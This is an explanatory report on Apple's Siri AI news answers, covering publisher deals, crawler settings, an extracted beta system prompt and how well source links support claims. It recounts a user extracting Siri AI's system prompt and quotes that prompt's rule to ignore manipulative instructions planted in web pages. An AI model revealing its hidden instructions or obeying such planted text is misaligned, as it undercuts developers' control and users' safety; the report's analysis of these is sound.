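# Source links and accuracy claims in Siri AI's news answers

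## Siri AI and the publisher agreements of November 30, 2026

Siri AI is the version of Apple's voice assistant, Siri, that Apple announced on June 8, 2026. It answers spoken or typed questions in conversation and can search the web. Apple still labels it a beta. On November 30, 2026, Apple announced commercial agreements with news publishers, including the Associated Press (AP), the BBC and The Washington Post. The agreements let Siri AI use the publishers' reporting in its answers. Apple says the answers link to their sources and that the agreements will help make the answers more timely and accurate. These two claims need separate checking because an answer can link to an accurate article and still misreport it.

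In its June press release, Apple (2026) used the name Siri AI for several abilities. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and carry out tasks in apps. It can also fetch current information from the web and write an answer from it, an ability Apple calls "broad world knowledge". The publisher agreements concern only this last ability. Apple's examples in June were questions about when and where to see the next solar eclipse and when a musician is coming to town. One good page is enough to answer either question. News is harder, because reports of the same event conflict and a figure that was right at noon may be wrong by evening.

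### Language models and retrieval

Siri AI belongs to Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its features that generate text and images. These features use Apple Foundation Models, a family of models that run partly on the user's device and partly on servers. In a joint statement with Apple on January 12, 2026, Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of these models, including those behind "a more personalized Siri", would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology.

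Siri AI writes its answers with language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, usually a likelier token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In training, engineers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Further training steers it toward answers that people find useful or that pass some check.

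The model does not look up facts in this procedure, but it absorbs many of them because they help it predict text. For example, it predicts the next word after "the capital of France is" better if it has absorbed that the capital is Paris. But suppose someone asks who won yesterday's mayoral election in a mid-sized city. Because the training text contained thousands of reports on mayoral elections, the model can produce a sentence that reads just like one, with a winner, a margin and a defeated incumbent. Its training ended months before the vote, so the name is at best a guess from earlier coverage. Developers train models to state that they lack the information in such cases, with only partial success.

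Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model writes anything, other software finds pages relevant to the question and gives the model their text along with the question. If one of those pages names the new mayor, the name is in the text the model is continuing, so the answer is far more likely to include it. The answer can still be wrong, because the search may return a report on the previous election, the page may contain an error, or the model may condense two articles into one sentence and give a candidate the other candidate's share of the vote. But recent events require retrieval. A model that finished training in the spring contains nothing about November, so an answer about November depends on what publishers reported and whether the software found it.

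### Release and availability

Apple opened Siri AI to developers on June 8 and to the public on September 14, the day it released iOS 27, this year's iPhone operating system. Siri AI was initially available only in English. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish were due to follow in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*, and did so in iOS 27.2 and the matching updates for Apple's other devices.

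Apple gives version 27.2 as the minimum in its November 30 announcement, and by then that version had been public for exactly five weeks. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported the release on October 26. Tsai (2026), in *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*, quotes a MacRumors report from the same day that lists the same five new languages. Apple's own notice about the languages is also dated October 26.

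Many people who own an Apple device cannot use Siri AI. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro or any model from the iPhone 16 on, an iPad or Mac with an M1 chip or later (a few other models also qualify), an Apple Vision Pro, or a recent Apple Watch with a supported iPhone nearby. Apple bars users under 13. In the European Union, it offers Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple said in November that it was working with the EU "in an attempt to find a path forward". In June, Apple also said Siri AI would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements there. The November notice does not mention China.

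Siri AI relies in part on models that run on servers, and Apple also limits how much each person can use them per day. Apple does not give a number, but says the limit varies with the feature, the complexity of the request and the demand on the system, and that more access will be available for a fee "in the future". 9to5Mac reported from Apple's September event that most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would include extra use.

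### The announcement and the first partners

In August, MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Apple had approached publishers with multiyear contracts. On November 30, Apple announced that it would use "past and real-time reporting" from select publications in broad world knowledge answers. Because "past" reporting includes archives, the agreements could affect answers about events from ten years ago as well as from this morning. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* reports that Apple will pay publishers according to how much of their content it uses.

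Apple named 21 organisations. They include AP, whose reports other news outlets republish worldwide, and the public broadcasters of Britain, Australia and New Zealand (the BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and RNZ). The list also includes CNN, The Guardian, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, South Korea's The Chosun Daily, three Canadian newspaper publishers, and magazine publishers such as Condé Nast and People Inc. USA TODAY Co. contributes its national paper and local papers, among which Apple mentioned The Arizona Republic, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean.

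Apple's list is incomplete, ending with "and many more" and a promise of additional publishers. The New York Times and Reuters are not on it, but that does not show that they have no agreement. The list also leans heavily toward English. Siri AI works in French, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, but none of the named organisations is based in France, Japan, Portugal, Brazil or Spain. Apple says it will sign global and regional publishers for "locally relevant news content" as Siri AI expands. Until then, the agreements probably offer much less to someone asking about local politics in Osaka than to someone asking in Phoenix.

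Newsmax, a right-wing American cable channel and website, drew most of the criticism. Darcy (2026), in *Apple's Rotten Source*, reported on the evening of the announcement that its inclusion had outraged executives at other news organizations. Newsmax had broadcast false claims that voting machines altered the 2020 presidential election, and it settled defamation suits brought by the machines' makers, Dominion and Smartmatic. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Apple AI will promote far-right propaganda*, put the combined cost at roughly $100 million. They add that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, scored Newsmax at 20 out of 100, and that Apple's rules for Apple News, its separate news app, exclude outlets that publish "factual inaccuracies". Christopher Ruddy, Newsmax's chief executive, defended the deal by saying that AI platforms should give access to "a broad diversity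 of credible news sources and perspectives".

Crosby and Sims also suggest a motive for Apple's deal with Newsmax. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned Apple in a letter that a technology company may break the law if it promotes or suppresses news articles for their politics. The order of events is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of why Apple signed Newsmax. The passage they quote from Ferguson concerns news aggregators and feeds, and no one has published evidence from inside the negotiations. Apple has not explained how it chooses partners, so a reader cannot take the word "partner" as a mark of reliability.

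### Whether partner reporting was already in use

AP and Apple described the same agreement on the same day in different tenses. AP (2026) headed its statement "AP news is now available through Siri AI", while Apple wrote that partners' reporting "will be integrated". Taken literally, the statements mean that AP went first and the other partners will follow, but press offices are rarely that exact. AP's headline may only mean that the contract is in force, and AP stories on the open web may have been appearing in Siri AI's answers before there was any contract. Apple also switches to the present tense a few lines later, writing that the partnerships "allow" Siri AI to refer to up-to-date news sources. Its future tense cannot refer to a pending software update, because iOS 27.2 had already come out in October.

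A small test from that day is slight evidence against AP's version. Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, asked Siri AI for Monday's news, the weekend's news and news around Boston. The three answers linked to seven pages in total. Only one page had work by a named partner, a USA TODAY Co. article, and the link went to a copy on Yahoo News. None of the links went to AP, although one would expect a newly connected AP to appear in an answer about the day's top stories. But this was one person asking three questions on the first day, and Apple may be switching the feature on in stages. The most plausible reading is that the contracts had begun but the integration had not, or had only partly, so tests of Siri AI in these weeks may not be a fair measure of the agreements.

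Apple could clear this up by publishing a start date for each publisher, but it has not done so and did not respond to Scire's request for comment. Shalev (2026), in *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning*, notes that Newsmax announced its agreement a day after Apple did and that neither company disclosed terms.

Apple also has not explained how it gets the articles. It could read them on the public web, as its crawler Applebot already does with other sites, or take a direct feed from each publisher. The method affects accuracy because a feed can carry a newspaper's correction to Apple within seconds, whereas a crawler picks it up only on its next visit. A feed could also include paywalled articles. Apple has not said whether it may train its models on partners' work in addition to retrieving it for answers.

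The largest gap in what Apple has disclosed concerns ranking. The agreements add to the sources Siri AI already had. For the Boston question, it linked to The Boston Globe and two local television stations, none of them on Apple's list. For many questions, then, the software will have to choose between partner publishers and other sources, and also among the partners. Apple has not disclosed whether a partner's article gets preference over a better one from a site with no contract, or whether a publisher's record for accuracy counts at all. It has given no rule for predicting whether an answer about voting machines in the 2020 election might rest on AP, Newsmax or both.

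## How a web page becomes a source in a Siri AI answer

Apple has documented roughly the first half of the process that turns a news article into a source for a Siri AI answer. Its support page *About Applebot* explains how its crawler, Applebot, collects pages and how publishers can keep them out of AI answers. PPC Land (2026) dates these rules to June 8, the day Apple announced Siri AI. In the second half, a language model searches, writes the answer and adds links. The best evidence for this half is a copy of Siri AI's instructions that a user extracted from the first beta. The support page and the instructions are both almost six months older than the publisher agreements, so neither covers them.

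In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Apple was building an "answer engine" known internally as World Knowledge Answers. Particle.news' *Apple Reportedly Reaches Deal to Test Google Gemini* relays that it would combine web crawling, search technology and a language model, and was planned for release in spring 2026. Briefly's *Apple's rumored AI search tool for Siri could rely on Google* lists three parts: a planner to interpret the request, a search system to scan the web or the user's own data, and a summarizer to write up the results. Apple has not confirmed that it built Siri AI this way. But MacRumors describes a "system orchestrator" in iOS 27 that coordinates Apple's models, and the extracted instructions mention a planner, so Apple probably kept much of this design.

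### Crawling and ranking

Suppose a local newspaper reports at 8 a.m. that the Mill Street bridge will close for repairs until March. Apple needs a copy of the article before Siri AI can use it.

Applebot first checks the newspaper's robots.txt, a text file that lists what each crawler may visit. Apple says Applebot obeys it. If the file has rules for Googlebot, Google's crawler, but none for Applebot, Applebot follows the Googlebot rules. Most newspapers want Google to find them, so a newspaper that doesn't know about Applebot probably allows it.

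Applebot may load the article as a browser would, running the page's scripts. If robots.txt blocks a script that loads the text, Apple may get only the headline and menu. Apple also keeps copies of pages to avoid fetching them again unnecessarily. It does not disclose how soon Applebot returns to a news article or how long it uses a copy.

The article then enters an index, the database that search software searches instead of the live web. Apple names five factors that may affect a page's rank in its web search: how users engage with the results, how well the page matches the search terms, the number and quality of links from other pages, the user's approximate location, and the page's design. Apple assigns these factors no fixed weights.

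Apple's list of five ranking factors does not include a publisher's record for accuracy, commercial agreements, or the date of publication. Apple wrote the list before it announced any such agreements. The missing date is odd, because an hour-old article has few links and few clicks, so a ranking that used only these factors would bury a lot of breaking news. Apple presumably takes the date into account somewhere.

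The idea that this ranking selects the pages for Siri AI is also an inference. Apple lists the five factors for search results, and says only that Applebot's data "may" provide context and up-to-date content for AI answers. It does not say that all of Siri AI's web pages come from Applebot. If some came from another company's index, a publisher's Applebot settings might not apply to them.

### What the publisher settings do

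Apple's page describes four settings that the newspaper could use to restrict the bridge article. They are easy to confuse, and one has a misleading name.

The bluntest option is to disallow Applebot in robots.txt. Apple then gets no copy of the article from the newspaper's site for search, answers or training. Someone who asks Siri AI about the bridge gets an answer based on other pages, if there are any. But the rule covers only the newspaper's own site. If the newspaper lets a portal such as Yahoo News republish the article, the portal's settings apply to that copy. PPC Land also cites a BuzzStream analysis of 4 million AI citations, which found that blocking AI crawlers rarely stops AI systems from citing a publisher. The systems can use copies made before the block or find the content through search results. The analysis covers AI systems in general, so Siri AI may behave differently.

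Applebot-Extended is a name that a publisher can disallow in robots.txt to tell Apple not to train its general-purpose foundation models on pages that Applebot has collected. It does not crawl pages itself. If the newspaper disallows only Applebot-Extended, the bridge article stays in Apple's search and Siri AI can still use it in answers.

The newspaper can keep the article out of AI answers by adding a nosnippet tag to the page's code. Apple will still list the article in search, but without a description, and will not give its text to a model that is writing an answer. The newspaper can address the tag to Applebot alone, since a tag addressed to all crawlers may also remove the article's description from other search engines. A PDF has no place for such a tag, so the newspaper's server can send the same instruction along with the file.

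The last setting, isAccessibleForFree, is a label in the page's structured data, the machine-readable description that many sites embed for search engines. Setting it to false marks the article as paywalled. Apple then keeps the article out of AI answers but may still show it in search. The label covers the whole page, so the newspaper cannot offer Siri AI the opening paragraphs and withhold the rest.

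Neither nosnippet nor the paywall label prevents training. Apple implies this about the paywall label by referring publishers who object to training to Applebot-Extended. For nosnippet, the evidence is that Apple's list of its effects does not include training. A publisher that wants to appear in search but stay out of both answers and training therefore needs two settings, one for answers and one for training.

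The table shows what Apple's rules allow it to do with the copy of an article on the newspaper's own site when the newspaper uses only one setting. A "yes" does not mean Apple uses the article.

| Setting | Search listing | AI answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applebot disallowed | No | No | No |
| Applebot-Extended disallowed | Yes | Yes | No |
| nosnippet | Title only | No | Yes |
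| isAccessibleForFree set to false | Yes | No | Yes |

### Paywalled articles and partner publishers

Many publishers probably did not intend the effect in the last row. For years, Google has asked subscription sites to put the same label on paywalled pages so that it can distinguish paywalls from attempts to deceive its crawler. A newspaper that added the label for Google is now excluded from Siri AI's answers by default, at least under the June rules.

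This makes the agreements of November 30 harder to interpret, because several partner publishers, including The Washington Post and The Atlantic, sell subscriptions. If the June rules still apply to them, Siri AI cannot use any article they have labelled as paywalled, and a deal that reportedly pays by use would earn them nothing for those articles. Publishers are unlikely to have signed on those terms, so the agreements probably give Apple access to at least some paywalled work, through either a separate feed or an exception to the label. Nobody has disclosed such access, though, and Apple mentions neither paywalls nor Applebot's settings in its November announcement.

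If there is such an exception, some source links may lead to paywalled pages. Apple says the links let people explore a topic "directly on the publisher's platform", but doesn't say whether non-subscribers can read the full article there.

The June rules also have a gap, because they exclude pages that carry the label and some paywalled pages may not carry it. If a page is unlabelled, Siri AI could use whatever text the site sent to Applebot. That might be two paragraphs or the whole article, depending on how the publisher built its paywall.

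### The extracted system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's conversation to instruct the model. julianschiavo, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, published what appears to be Siri AI's system prompt in *siri_prompt.md*. It comes from an iPhone session on the afternoon of June 8, just after developers received the first beta.

The text is probably genuine. The file includes a session log with the phone's reply to a request for system information, so it looks like a copied record rather than a chatbot's attempt to recall its instructions. Cassinelli quotes the same opening in *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself* and reports seeing it in several places online. But the text comes from a beta, Apple did not publish it, and Apple changed the prompt within two weeks, so the version released to the public in September may differ.

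In the June text, the model gets outside information by calling tools, which are functions that other software runs. The search tool is called "find". For a question about the world, the model sends it a query phrased as a complete question. If a user types "mill street bridge closed?", the model might send "When will the Mill Street bridge reopen?" The search software fetches up to 50 passages and gives the model ten by default. The model can instead get five for a simple fact, or 20 or 50 for a harder question. Each batch includes relevance scores, which help the model decide whether to get more of the passages. It can call the tool up to three times per request.

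The prompt does not explain how the search software computes the scores or cuts pages into passages. But the model apparently works from excerpts, so if the bridge article mentions in its twelfth paragraph that the city may extend the closure, the model may never receive that paragraph.

The model receives each passage as a record with its own identifier. When it uses information from a record, it must put a citation containing that identifier right next to the claim, even for facts that "feel like general knowledge". A claim based on several records needs several identifiers. The model must copy the identifiers exactly from the search results and may not collect them in a list at the end.

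The model cites sources by identifier instead of writing their web addresses. Other software presumably looks up the page for each identifier and displays the link, although the prompt does not describe that step. If so, Siri AI is unlikely to link to a page that never existed, as chatbots sometimes do when they write an address token by token. It can still cite the wrong record. Suppose the search also returns an article about the Mill Road bridge in another city, and the model attaches that article's identifier to the claim about Mill Street. The link would work, but the page would not support the claim.

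At the start of the prompt, Apple asks for "sourced citations grounding every claim". Apple was more cautious in public, saying only that answers "may include links to sources" on its Applebot page from the same day. In August, TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* noted that Apple had not publicly explained how it would cite or link to publishers. In its November announcement, Apple no longer used "may" when describing the links.

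Apple seems to want citations partly for their looks. The prompt's opening lists them among the elements of "visually rich responses", next to pictures and app-style cards, and a later passage calls for "attribution making sources feel solid". These are instructions to a language model, which usually follows them but can fail to. The model has to check its own claims and identifiers before it responds, and the prompt does not mention any separate software that would reject an answer with a missing citation.

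The citation rules may not apply to some news answers. When search results can directly answer a user's first message, the model is supposed to turn on an option that shows the results immediately, and the planner does not run again. One of the prompt's examples is a request for the "latest headlines about the election". Another component, perhaps the summarizer from the 2025 plan, then has to turn the results into an answer, and its instructions are not in the file. This could be one reason some real answers lack links, though nobody outside Apple can confirm it.

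When Siri speaks an answer, the user can't hear the citations, because they are markup in the text. The phone signals to the model whether the user will mainly see the response or hear it. Either way, the model starts with a core answer, which contains the citations and runs to 100 to 250 tokens, or very roughly 75 to 190 words. Apple wants the model to write this part as if it had a single breath to say it. Lists, pictures and further detail come afterwards.

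The prompt requires Siri AI to name each option aloud when the user must choose between them in speech, but it has no such rule for publishers. A driver who asks about the bridge could hear a date without learning which newspaper reported it. The prompt's rule headed "Never narrate your sources" concerns personal data and is meant to prevent phrases like "Based on your messages". Because the file records a session in display mode, it may lack further instructions that Apple gives the model for speech.

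### How a source's mistake reaches the answer

Now suppose the reporter misread the city's schedule, and the bridge will actually stay closed until May.

The prompt requires the model to treat tool results as authoritative for the facts they report and to prefer information in records to its own knowledge. This is generally reasonable, because even a careless article is better evidence about a new closure than anything the model learned in training. Apple also tells the model to leave out claims it cannot support and to state a connection between two things only if a source does. These rules should make the model fabricate less.

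They offer little protection against a page that is wrong. The passage gives March, so the model writes March and cites the article, and a user who opens the link will find the same false date there. If the user objects that a sign at the bridge gives May, the model may even reply that March is correct, because its prompt includes an instruction to correct users' factual errors plainly.

More sources do not necessarily help. Under its prompt, the model should merge results about the same event into one answer and prefer the most recent among duplicates. That works well if the newspaper corrects its article at noon and Apple has the new copy. But if another site rewrites the morning version at 3 p.m. and keeps the wrong month, the newest article repeats the mistake. The prompt contains no instruction to compare publishers' reliability or to tell the user that sources disagree. Apple's search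 software might do some of this comparison before the model receives the results, but Apple does not list reliability among its ranking factors.

An outdated copy produces a more confusing error. If Applebot fetched the article at 8:10 a.m. and Apple is still using that copy at 1 p.m., Siri AI might answer "March" when the linked page now gives May. To the user, Siri AI appears to have misread the article, but it correctly repeated an earlier version. A tester who checks answers only against the live page would count this as a model error, although the cause is how often Apple refreshes its copies.

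The prompt does include a safeguard against web pages with text written to manipulate an AI system, such as a hidden order to send the user's messages somewhere. The model must ignore such orders and treat everything in a record as data. This rule doesn't keep out false statements, such as an invented closing date, because they are also data.

These conclusions come from the wording of the prompt, and a model may do better than its instructions require. For instance, it might leave out the date if a passage has the bridge reopening before it closes. Users cannot count on that, especially when the error is as ordinary as a wrong month.

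### Why Siri AI refuses to read a pasted link

A user who doubts the answer might paste the article's address into Siri AI and ask what it says. In the second beta, Apple told Siri AI to refuse such requests. *Apple tells Siri AI to clearly refuse requests to summarize URLs* (Mendes, 2026) reported the new rule on June 24. According to iPhone Islam's *Siri AI in iOS 27 refuses to summarize web pages*, the rule covers any request to summarise, read or extract information from a web address. Siri AI must reply that it cannot access web pages and must not suggest an alternative.

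The June 8 prompt helps explain why an assistant that answers questions from web pages would reply this way. The web search it describes accepts a question and a number of results, but not an address. The model can use that search to find passages about the Mill Street bridge, but not to request a particular article. The second beta therefore probably did not remove an ability. KNTS likewise notes in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* that Siri AI already could not read pasted links, and that the new rule only made the refusal more direct.

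Apple has not explained the rule. iPhone Islam suggests it fits Apple's caution about privacy and copyright, which is plausible. Apple's settings for publishers govern pages that Applebot has collected. If Siri AI fetched a page live at a user's request, Apple would have to decide whether the same settings applied.

KNTS adds that Safari, Apple's web browser, can still summarise a page the user has open. But a summary is a poor substitute for the article when checking an answer, because it is also machine-written and could contain errors. These reports all cover the second beta, and Apple may have relaxed the rule before the September release. If it has not, a user who wants to know whether the newspaper wrote "March" has to open the link and read the article.

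## What a source link shows: naming, linking and supporting a claim

A user can check Siri AI's answer about the Mill Street bridge by opening the link only if the linked page gives a reopening date. The link might instead lead to the newspaper's homepage, or to an article about the bridge that never mentions March. Many people would still say that Siri AI "links to its source" in all three cases.

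For example, the answer "The bridge will reopen in March, according to the Gazette" attributes the fact to a newspaper, the Gazette. Attribution tells the reader which organisation reported a fact, and it doesn't need a link. Siri AI could also link to the Gazette's site, to its article on the bridge, or to a page that supports the claim, meaning any page stating that the bridge will reopen in March.

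Support is the most useful of these to someone checking an answer, but naming or linking to a publisher doesn't guarantee it. The Gazette's article may support the claim about March but not the answer's next sentence, about the cost of the repairs. An article can also support a claim when the answer neither names nor links to the original publisher. If Yahoo News republishes the Gazette's article, that copy supports the date just as well. But a link to it doesn't lead to the Gazette's site, and a user who sees only the label "Yahoo News" may never learn who did the reporting.

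In November, Apple wrote that responses "include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", meaning the pages the software used. If the model used the Gazette's article but misread March as May, a link to the article would fulfil that promise, but the answer would still be wrong. The headline of iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) described these as "links to the original reporting", which Apple didn't say. If Siri AI took the date from a blog's rewrite of the Gazette's article, a link to the blog would fit Apple's wording but not the headline's.

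Users can't see which pages Siri AI used, so they can only compare the answer with the pages it links to. The usual measures of citation quality are based on the same comparison.

### Citation coverage and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for answers with links. Citation coverage, which they call citation recall, is the share of an answer's claims that the linked pages support. Citation precision is the share of its links that support the claim they are attached to. As fractions:

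- Citation coverage = claims that their links fully support ÷ all claims about the world
- Citation precision = links that support their claim ÷ all links

Liu and colleagues used a test from a 2022 framework by Rashkin and colleagues to decide whether linked pages support a claim. The pages support it if an ordinary reader of them would agree with the claim when "According to the linked pages" is put in front of it. Every claim about the outside world counts toward coverage, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user don't count.

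Suppose Siri AI answers a question about the bridge with four claims and five links:

| Claim | Links attached | Links that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street bridge closed on Monday. | Gazette article; TV station's article | Both |
| It will reopen in March. | Gazette article; city press release | Gazette article |
| The repairs will cost $4 million. | Gazette homepage | None |
| Buses will use Ferry Road. | None | None |

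The linked pages support two of the four claims, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five links support the claim next to them, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

Either measure is easy to satisfy by itself. If Apple removed the two useless links, precision would rise to 3/3, but half the answer would still be unsupported. Liu and colleagues imagine a system that cites every page on the internet for every claim, which would give it high coverage but make its links of little use to anyone.

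A false answer can get a perfect score on both measures. If the Gazette's reporter misread the city's schedule, "March" still counts as supported. The claim about the buses may also be true even though it has no link. Liu and colleagues call what they measure verifiability, a term they took from Wikipedia, which requires sources that fully support each statement. They tested four AI search engines in early 2023, and those scores are too old to be evidence about Siri AI.

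### Nieman Lab's three questions

The only published test of Siri AI's news links appears to be the small one that Scire ran on November 30 for Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news industry. Siri AI answered three questions as follows.

| Question | Stories in the answer | Linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| News around Boston | Scire does not list them | Homepages of The Boston Globe and the local CBS and NBC stations |
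| Monday's top news | End of the hurricane season; Amazon's re:Invent conference; failed talks on a unity government in Israel; White House statement on Nvidia export controls; reports that Kim Jong Un will visit China | USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News; roundup from DailyAI |
| The weekend's news | Top three: seizure of United Fidelity Bank; Iranian threats to US data centers; Spain's political shift to the right | Page on The Profiler, a South African news site, about South Africa's presidency of a UN conference; press release about a supply-chain index |

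Coverage and precision are easiest to calculate for the weekend answer. Siri AI gave no link for any of the three stories it ranked highest, so coverage of those stories is 0 of 3. Its two links went to pages about smaller items. If the answer mentioned those items and the pages support what it said about them, precision is 2 of 2, and a tester who only clicked the links would have found nothing wrong.

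The missing links also conflict with a strict reading of Apple's promise. Unless the model made the three stories up, it must have taken them from pages that the search software found. Those pages were sources "referenced to generate the answer", and Siri AI didn't link to them. The Profiler's page may be an exception, because its address suggests that it is a daily roundup, which could have mentioned some of the three stories. GeekRadar's *Apple signs news publishers for Siri AI* (2026) rules this out, but it seems to rely entirely on Scire's account.

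The Profiler's page suggests that Siri AI can find new pages quickly. Its address includes the time 6 p.m. in South Africa, which is 11 a.m. in Boston, and Scire's article appeared at 2:36 p.m. If the page went up at the time in its address, it appeared in an answer less than four hours later.

The answer about Monday's top news had five stories and two links. One page can support several claims or none, so counting links doesn't measure coverage. The Yahoo page's address describes live news updates from Florida, so the page probably covered the end of the hurricane season. The other page, a roundup of AI news, could well include both Nvidia and Amazon. Neither page is an obvious source for the Israeli talks or Kim's trip. Coverage was probably no more than 3 of 5, but that is a guess from two web addresses.

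The Boston links name real local newsrooms but lead to their homepages rather than to articles. Siri AI may still have linked to the pages it used, since crawlers collect homepages too, and a homepage has enough headlines and short summaries for a model to write a decent roundup. In that case the homepages supported the answer when Siri AI wrote it. But as GeekRadar points out, the Globe may have a different lead story later that day, and even if the original item is still there, the reader has to work out which headline matches the answer.

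Scire gives the subjects of two answers but not their full wording, so nobody else can count the claims in them. The sentence about the bank seizure might have contained a date, a regulator and a sum of money, each of which would need support. Scire also doesn't report whether the linked pages supported the claims they accompanied. To find out, a tester would have to save each answer with copies of its linked pages and compare them claim by claim.

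This was a small, first-day test of a beta product, and the questions were very broad. No single article covers "the weekend's news", but a narrower question, such as why regulators seized United Fidelity Bank, might well have produced a link to an article about the seizure. Scire thought Siri AI answered "reasonably well" but criticized its links.

Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, also liked Siri AI, agreeing with Pogue, a technology writer, that it is useful and writing that it "really works". Pogue had run 125 tests in September to see how often it gets things right, not whether its links support its claims. Voorhees, in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, noticed gaps in its knowledge of current events over the summer and expects the agreements to help fill them. No further test of its news links seems to have appeared by December 5.

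### From "may include" to "include"

Apple did not mention source links in its press release when it introduced Siri AI in June. Search Engine Journal found only one mention in the launch materials, the "may include" sentence on Apple's Applebot page. Apple did not explain when or how often links would appear. Search Engine Roundtable's *Site Rules For Applebot-Extended Are Not Considered In Ranking For Search* (2026) reports that when Apple edited the page again in early September, it added only one line, on an unrelated matter. The cautious wording therefore seems to have stood until at least a week before the public release. In its November announcement, Apple wrote that responses "include" links, without the earlier "may."

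The source links appeared more than five months before the publisher agreements, so the agreements did not introduce them. iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, a hands-on report from June, describes accurate answers with source links on subjects such as biblical references, accounting principles and cameos in 1990s sitcoms. Lara (2026), in *How Siri AI Could Change Search*, also saw sources in that month's beta.

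The new wording may not reflect a change in the product either. Apple wrote the June sentence for website owners, and it had to cover requests that Siri AI doesn't answer from web pages. For example, when Lara searched for "Staples office chairs", Siri AI showed a map card for the nearest store and no web sources. The November sentence comes from a press release, where a company has less reason to allow for exceptions.

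Scire's results are consistent with both "may include" and "include", since each of the three answers had at least two links. They are less consistent with "the" in "links to the sources", which suggests that a reader can reach every page behind an answer. Siri AI offered no way to reach any of those pages for the weekend's top three stories.

### How the links look on screen

On an iPhone, the answer appears at the top of the screen, around the cutout Apple calls the Dynamic Island. According to MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI*, the user can swipe on it to get more information and ask follow-up questions.

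Lara, who manages search for the office-supply retailer Staples, ran eight shopping queries and describes written answers with a "Sources panel". Asked which office chair is best for tall people, Siri AI recommended chairs by Herman Miller and Steelcase. The panel cited a dozen review and roundup sites but neither company's product pages. Every answer ended with a warning that the AI may make mistakes and that the user should verify important details.

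A news answer could also name one outlet while relying on another site. Siri AI might write "The BBC reports that the talks have failed" when its only source was another site's summary of the BBC's story. The attribution would be correct, but the link would not let the user check what the BBC wrote.

A panel for the whole answer is also harder to use than links placed next to claims. If it lists a dozen pages, a user looking for the source of one date might have to open all twelve. Apple's software should have the information to match pages to claims, because the June system prompt required the model to put each citation beside its claim. A tester who sees only the panel can't calculate precision as Liu and colleagues define it, and can at best count the links that support anything in the answer, which is a more lenient standard.

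Developers can make links more exact than this. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for companies that build on its models, describes citations to a whole document, a block of text such as a paragraph, or a range of lines. Line ranges are the easiest for readers to check but the hardest for the model to produce, and OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems. Siri AI's model also cited passages under the June prompt, but Lara and Scire describe links to whole pages. If a link opens at the top of a long article, the user has to search for the passage that Apple's software had already found.

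The panel can also be empty. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* reports "Sources" popups with no sources in them during about a month of testing that ended in July. The example pictured involved a question about emails, and Apple may have fixed the fault before September.

### Spoken answers

Siri AI also works through AirPods and CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone from a car's dashboard, so people may hear an answer when they can't look at a screen. This is less of a problem when they have a phone in hand. *Siri AI Hands On* describes asking aloud for a beach hike near the Golden Gate Bridge and getting a spoken reply with text beside it. A swipe showed more detail.

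Someone listening on AirPods with the phone in a pocket can't see a link, so Siri has to name the source aloud. Saying "according to the Gazette" takes about a second. Naming the source matters most when people dispute its reliability, for instance if an answer about voting machines relied on Newsmax.

Hearing a publisher's name isn't enough to check a claim. The listener would have to find the conversation later in the Siri app, which keeps a history across the user's devices, and open the links there, if the app saves them. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often Siri AI names publishers aloud.

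### Republished and corrected articles

Many websites can carry the same news agency story. Suppose AP reports that a storm has killed four people, and Yahoo News and a local TV station both republish the story. If Siri AI links to both copies, both support the death toll, so precision is 2 of 2. But a user might think that two newsrooms had confirmed the toll, when only AP did the reporting.

The copies can also be out of date. GeekRadar notes that a newspaper may carry an agency's morning version after the agency has updated the story, and that the two versions can have the same byline but differ on an important number. If AP raises the toll from four to six that afternoon, an old copy on Yahoo News still supports an answer of "four", and that answer has no fault under the measures.

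Apple's November announcement does not make clear which address Siri AI should link to when an article appears on more than one site. Apple writes that the links go to the sources behind the answer and that they let people explore a topic "directly on the publisher's platform". Siri AI apparently used the Yahoo News copy of the USA TODAY Co. article in Scire's test, so one link could not have done both. Apple has not disclosed whether a partner earns anything when Siri AI uses its work through a portal such as Yahoo News.

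Corrections make the score depend on when the tester opens the link. If Siri AI answers "March" in the morning and the Gazette changes the date to May at noon, with a note, a tester will count the claim as supported only if they open the link before noon.

The live page no longer supports the answer, but it serves the user better because its note shows that March was wrong. An archived copy would keep the citation score high but leave the user misinformed. GeekRadar suggests that the most valuable link may be one that still opens "the right version of the story" the next day. For a corrected story, the right version depends on the user's purpose. Checking whether Siri AI reported its source faithfully requires the morning text, but a user who wants to know when the bridge will reopen needs the noon text.

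### Sentences drawn from two sources

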